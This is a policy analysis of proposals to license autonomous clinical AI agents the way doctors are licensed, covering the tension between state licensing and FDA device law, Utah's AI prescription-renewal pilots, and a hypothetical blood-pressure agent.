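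Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a related proposal in *JAMA* in April 2026. It covers agents that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case, according to the extract in Hodges (2026), *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman described how this would work at a rural health centre that has lost most of its physicians. The agent would have to at least match the median score of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients at the centre while clinicians reviewed its cases. Its licence might then let it take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician.

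Bergman's main reason is the shortage of doctors. Tools that help existing clinicians work faster can't make up for tens of thousands of missing physicians, and seeing more patients may worsen burnout. Only agents that work with little or no supervision would add capacity.

Bakul Patel, who directs digital health strategy and regulation at Google, and David Blumenthal of Harvard proposed a looser version in *JAMA Health Forum*. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that they would treat generative AI as "a novel form of intelligence" rather than a traditional device. It would take certification exams, work under expert clinicians, and be retrained and recertified periodically. They call this "an oversight mechanism", not a regulatory scheme, which leaves open whether certification would replace FDA authorisation or add to it. Google supplies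 foundation models, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues (2025) present licensing as a long-term option in *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare*. Their institute's summary, EKFZ for Digital Health's *Autonomous AI Agents in Healthcare*, describes several earlier steps. Regulators could extend enforcement discretion now, or create a separate category for agents outside device law. Voluntary pathways would come next, in which makers accept continuous oversight based on data from real use instead of a single decision before sale. Eventually, agents would go through structured training and gain autonomy only after performing safely. The researchers consider the voluntary pathways the most realistic option, and think regulatory sandboxes take too much of regulators' time to work at scale.

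| Proposal | Who would decide | What would end permission |
|---|---|---|
| Bressman's team | A federal digital licensing board, with FDA and state medical boards | The board could suspend or revoke the licence, and a hospital could switch the agent off |
| Bergman's team | A new office in the US health department, paid for by developers' fees | The licence would expire after one or two years unless renewed |
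| Patel and Blumenthal | FDA, or a national board run jointly by public and private bodies | Decertification |
| Freyer and colleagues | Regulators, through the voluntary pathways | Misconduct could send the product back to the ordinary device route |

### How far does the analogy hold?

Copies of an agent share their faults. If one doctor treats a fourteen-month-old potassium result as current, the mistake affects that doctor's patients, and a colleague may notice it. If the blood-pressure agent does the same, every clinic that uses it has the problem on the same day, and a second copy asked for another opinion would probably repeat the error.

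A correction to an agent can reach every copy at once, while retraining doctors takes years. Bressman's team would let the licensing board demand such corrections and publish a list of disciplined models. Suspension would be harder to use. When a board suspends one doctor, colleagues can usually take over the patients. If it suspended an agent that 200 clinics relied on, all of them would lose the service at once, so the board might hesitate even with good grounds.

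A new version of an agent may also be, in effect, a different practitioner. Doctors who take a course keep nearly all their old skills, but an agent with a new foundation model may stop asking about missed doses. Bressman's team proposes repeating the tests every year, and Bergman's proposed licences would last a year or two. A licence could outlast the model that was tested, since a supplier may retire a model after about a year.

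Exams cost much less to repeat for software than for people, so a licensing office could require them for every new version. Repeating a residency would be harder because it takes patients and clinicians' time. Chevon Rariy, a member of FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, supports the comparison with clinical training but told Craven that burnt-out clinicians can't realistically audit every output. A licensing scheme would therefore need rules on which changes require a new residency. Device makers already face a similar problem when they write a predetermined change control plan.

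Licensing also works partly because doctors fear losing their livelihoods. Software has no livelihood, so any deterrent has to act on a company or a person. Under the scheme from Bressman's team, the supervising clinician and institution would be liable for an agent with a restricted licence or a higher-risk function, and liability would shift to the developer as the agent's autonomy increased. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from a group that drafts legislation for conservative state lawmakers, would license the company that operates the AI. This provides someone to deter, but it makes the licensee much like the manufacturer that device law already holds responsible.

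Exam results probably predict an agent's work less well than a doctor's. A student who passes a licensing exam has also spent years with patients and can usually do many things the exam leaves out. A language model can pass without that experience or those skills and then do badly with members of the public, as the models in Bean's trial did. Bressman says that passing a board-style exam is "no longer a meaningful benchmark", because a model can do well and still invent facts or tell users what they want to hear. This is a serious criticism of the first requirement in Bergman's scheme. The supervised period could still expose these faults if reviewers looked for them.

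Bergman's plan to license an agent for one setting has better support than a general licence to practise, which is roughly what a doctor gets. Fan and colleagues argue that autonomy is a property of a particular task, setting and set of permissions, not of a model. They also warn that evidence from simulated patients transfers poorly to real care.

Emanuel has since complicated the case for supervised practice. In an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, he and three co-authors, including the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, argued that where AI consistently outperforms doctors, human correction is likely to worsen its performance. Medical Economics reports that they based this on data from medicine and other fields. If they are right, when a supervisor disagrees with the agent during the residency, the supervisor might be the one who is wrong. Supervisors can still be useful as assessors, but the licensing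 office would have to examine disagreements and patients' outcomes instead of marking the agent down every time a doctor overruled it.

### States license practice, FDA regulates products

In the United States, states decide who may practise medicine, and FDA decides which devices companies may sell. Federal law also relies on the states' licensing decisions, since a pharmacy may generally dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed to administer it.

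An agent that a state allows to prescribe may still need FDA authorisation. Bressman argues that software that renews prescriptions on its own meets the definition of a device under FDA's own guidance. Utah and the company behind its first pilot maintain that prescribing is medical practice, which is for the state to regulate. Both could be right, because state law can reserve a task for clinicians while federal law treats the software that performs it as a device.

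A state exam for agents could also conflict with federal law. Section 521 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars states from setting safety or effectiveness requirements for a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Courts have applied this limit more strictly to devices with premarket approval than to those with 510(k) clearance. The legal experts in Law360's report, however, doubted FDA's authority over devices that do a doctor's job and saw a risk of confusion among regulators.

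Congress could settle the matter. Bressman mentions a pending bill, apparently the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), that would let AI systems prescribe with state approval. It hadn't left committee by April 2026. Under H.R. 238, an AI system could count as a prescriber only if the state had authorised it and FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill would therefore add a state decision to device law without replacing it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both houses pass it first.

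Bergman's team wants Congress to go further and make a federal certificate of competence binding on the states, which would still control scope of practice, supervision and enforcement. Companies that sell medical agents are also lobbying for one national licence, according to Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*. They complain that state-by-state approval slows them down. Whether a single licence would benefit patients depends on how demanding it is.

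Policy groups are offering model bills to the states. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) has three classes of licence and four levels of autonomy, and guarantees a decision within 90 days of a complete application. This deadline leaves little time for a residency unless supervised practice comes before the application or after the licence. An earlier draft, Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), defines a "Clinical AI Service" to separate professional services from commercial devices. A state can use that label in its own law, but renaming a product doesn't remove it from the federal definition of a device.

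### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began an experiment under a year-long agreement with Doctronic, a New York start-up whose AI handles renewals of existing prescriptions. The conditions covered include hypertension, diabetes and thyroid disease (Medical Economics, 2026). Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for companies whose products don't fit them. The state also agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

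The system can renew 191 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, handle controlled substances or change a treatment plan. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the opening phase. Doctronic would then check 10% of cases, and later a random sample. In August, seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that doctors were still reviewing every request. The results so far therefore show how often doctors agreed with the system, but not what happens when nobody checks its decisions.

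Utah published five months of results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed a new laboratory test. For every 1,000 requests, the reviewing physician agreed with about 655 of the 720 recommended renewals and wanted more information on the other 65. Physicians thought about 87 of the remaining 280 cases didn't need to be passed on.

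Doctronic also has a higher approval figure that includes second opinions. A second physician reviewed the cases where the first hesitated, and at least one of them approved 97% of recommended renewals. Seeking second opinions only in those cases could only raise the rate of agreement. No second physician checked the 655 renewals that the first had accepted, where both the AI and the doctor could have missed something. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

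The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents by its three-month update. It also said it lacked robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most of the measurements that could show it for later phases. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which would normally judge whether somebody is fit to prescribe, learned of the agreement only after the system had gone live. In April it asked the state to suspend the programme immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, and that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on poor treatment "for months or years". For example, renewing the prescription of the patient who averages 152/94 on 10 milligrams of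 lisinopril would stay within every limit in the agreement, but the patient's blood pressure would remain too high unless the system asked for recent readings and passed the case to a doctor.

The state replied that physicians were reviewing every recommendation, and it has since set up a working group with the board. National physicians' groups have also objected, and the head of the American Medical Association told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk. Doctors have an economic interest in this dispute, and under the earlier Cicero bill, regulators must not protect that interest. But the board's complaint about refills is clinical, and the state could test it by measuring how many patients with renewed prescriptions have their condition under control.

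The FDA has not intervened, and the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to. But Utah can't waive federal law, so the FDA could still enforce it against the company later.

Utah has meanwhile approved more pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic, and reports that two large health systems have joined. Legion Health renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, and its agreement with the state looks more like a residency than Doctronic's does. A physician must review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the AI's decisions must match the physician's more than 98% of the time. Physicians review the next 1,000 retrospectively, and the match rate must be above 99%, according to the Utah Department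 of Commerce. They then check a random sample each month.

These pass marks are stricter than they look. Legion can have at most four disagreements in the first 250 cases and nine in the next 1,000. If physicians agree with its AI 97% of the time in the long run, Legion has about a one-in-eight chance of passing the first test and almost no chance of passing the second. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fall well short, although the two companies may count agreement differently. But even if none of the 1,250 cases involved serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 420.

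The pilots have so far done little to establish who pays for an error. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, thinks Doctronic's contract is unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she says the courts haven't worked out liability for AI because few such claims have reached them. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. Insurance may pay an injured patient, but a state that suspends its conduct rules gives up part of the discipline that gives a medical licence its value.

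### Does anyone need new rules?

AdvaMed's medical imaging division told FDA after the November 2024 advisory meeting that existing device law was "likely sufficiently robust" for generative AI. As Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, the division pointed out that makers must already show how they control variable outputs before FDA authorises a device. It saw no need for new powers until someone had shown a gap in the existing ones.

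The American College of Radiology, whose members use many of these products, disagreed. It wanted FDA to significantly adapt its premarket evaluation, publish guidance on foundation models and require validation at each site. It also wanted controls to depend on how qualified the users are and whether they can step in before an error affects care. The college thought FDA might need new legal powers, but it didn't ask for a different kind of regulator.

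Both letters came well before FDA's August 2026 paper, which took up some of the college's requests, including one for more information about foundation models. AdvaMed's argument is strong for imaging software, because a company that sells a tool for drafting X-ray reports can say what the tool is for and test it on X-rays. It is weaker for an agent that accepts any request, because the maker can't show control over outputs in uses it never listed. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) make a similar distinction in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They think existing frameworks can handle many single-purpose tools and see licensing as a more flexible option for generative AI. But they expect some central regulation will still be needed, and they doubt that medical boards could develop the expertise to judge AI.

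RAPS reports that FDA received a wide variety of advice in comments on its August paper, but no published count appears to show how many commenters favoured licences over device rules. The better-known comments are mostly about how to apply device law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports FDA's idea of rating products by autonomy and harm, but warns that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay patients' access and discourage investment. A regulator could address that concern, or hold developers accountable as provider groups demand in Vaidya's report, without licensing agents.

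### A licence for the blood-pressure agent

Suppose Congress adopted the licensing scheme from Bergman's team and the blood-pressure company applied. Its agent would first have to take exams that suit it badly. The questions would cover childbirth and broken bones, which the agent should never handle, and a strong foundation model would probably be enough to answer most of them correctly. The exams would not show whether the agent can find last week's potassium result when a laboratory has filed it under another name.

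The supervised period would test that, because the agent would work with a real clinic's records. But each clinic would see few cases. If 200 clinics shared the agent's 8,000 monthly sessions equally, each would have 40. If the agent proposed a higher dose in a fifth of those, each clinic would see about eight proposals a month. At that rate, one clinic would need about 31 months to review 250 proposals, the number in Legion's opening stage, but the licence would last two years at most.

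Ten clinics could review 250 proposals together in about three months. But Bergman considers local validation "nonnegotiable", because a vendor's good results elsewhere may not hold for a hospital's own patients. A sensible compromise would be to pool cases for the licence and then require a shorter check at each new clinic, on the tasks that depend most on local records.

The licence would then define a scope, such as proposing lisinopril doses for adults without kidney disease at clinics that have passed the local check. This scope would resemble the intended use in a device clearance and would specify the setting and the supervision. The company would have the same trouble keeping conversations within that scope.

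An expiry date would make more difference, because every year or two the company would have to show, using results from its own patients, that the agent should still be permitted. The clinic would also have a formal duty to oversee the agent and report what went wrong, which American device law doesn't require of a doctor's office. Congress could add both requirements to device law without creating a new office.

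Device clearance can't give the agent authority to prescribe. UpDoc adjusts insulin only within limits that a clinician has prescribed. The version of the blood-pressure agent that sends its own orders to the pharmacy has no such prescription covering each new dose. Even with full premarket approval, it would need state law, and probably federal law, to recognise it as a prescriber. A licence could provide that recognition if its scope included prescribing, though Bergman's own example doesn't include it. The version that drafts orders doesn't need this recognition, because a clinician signs each one.
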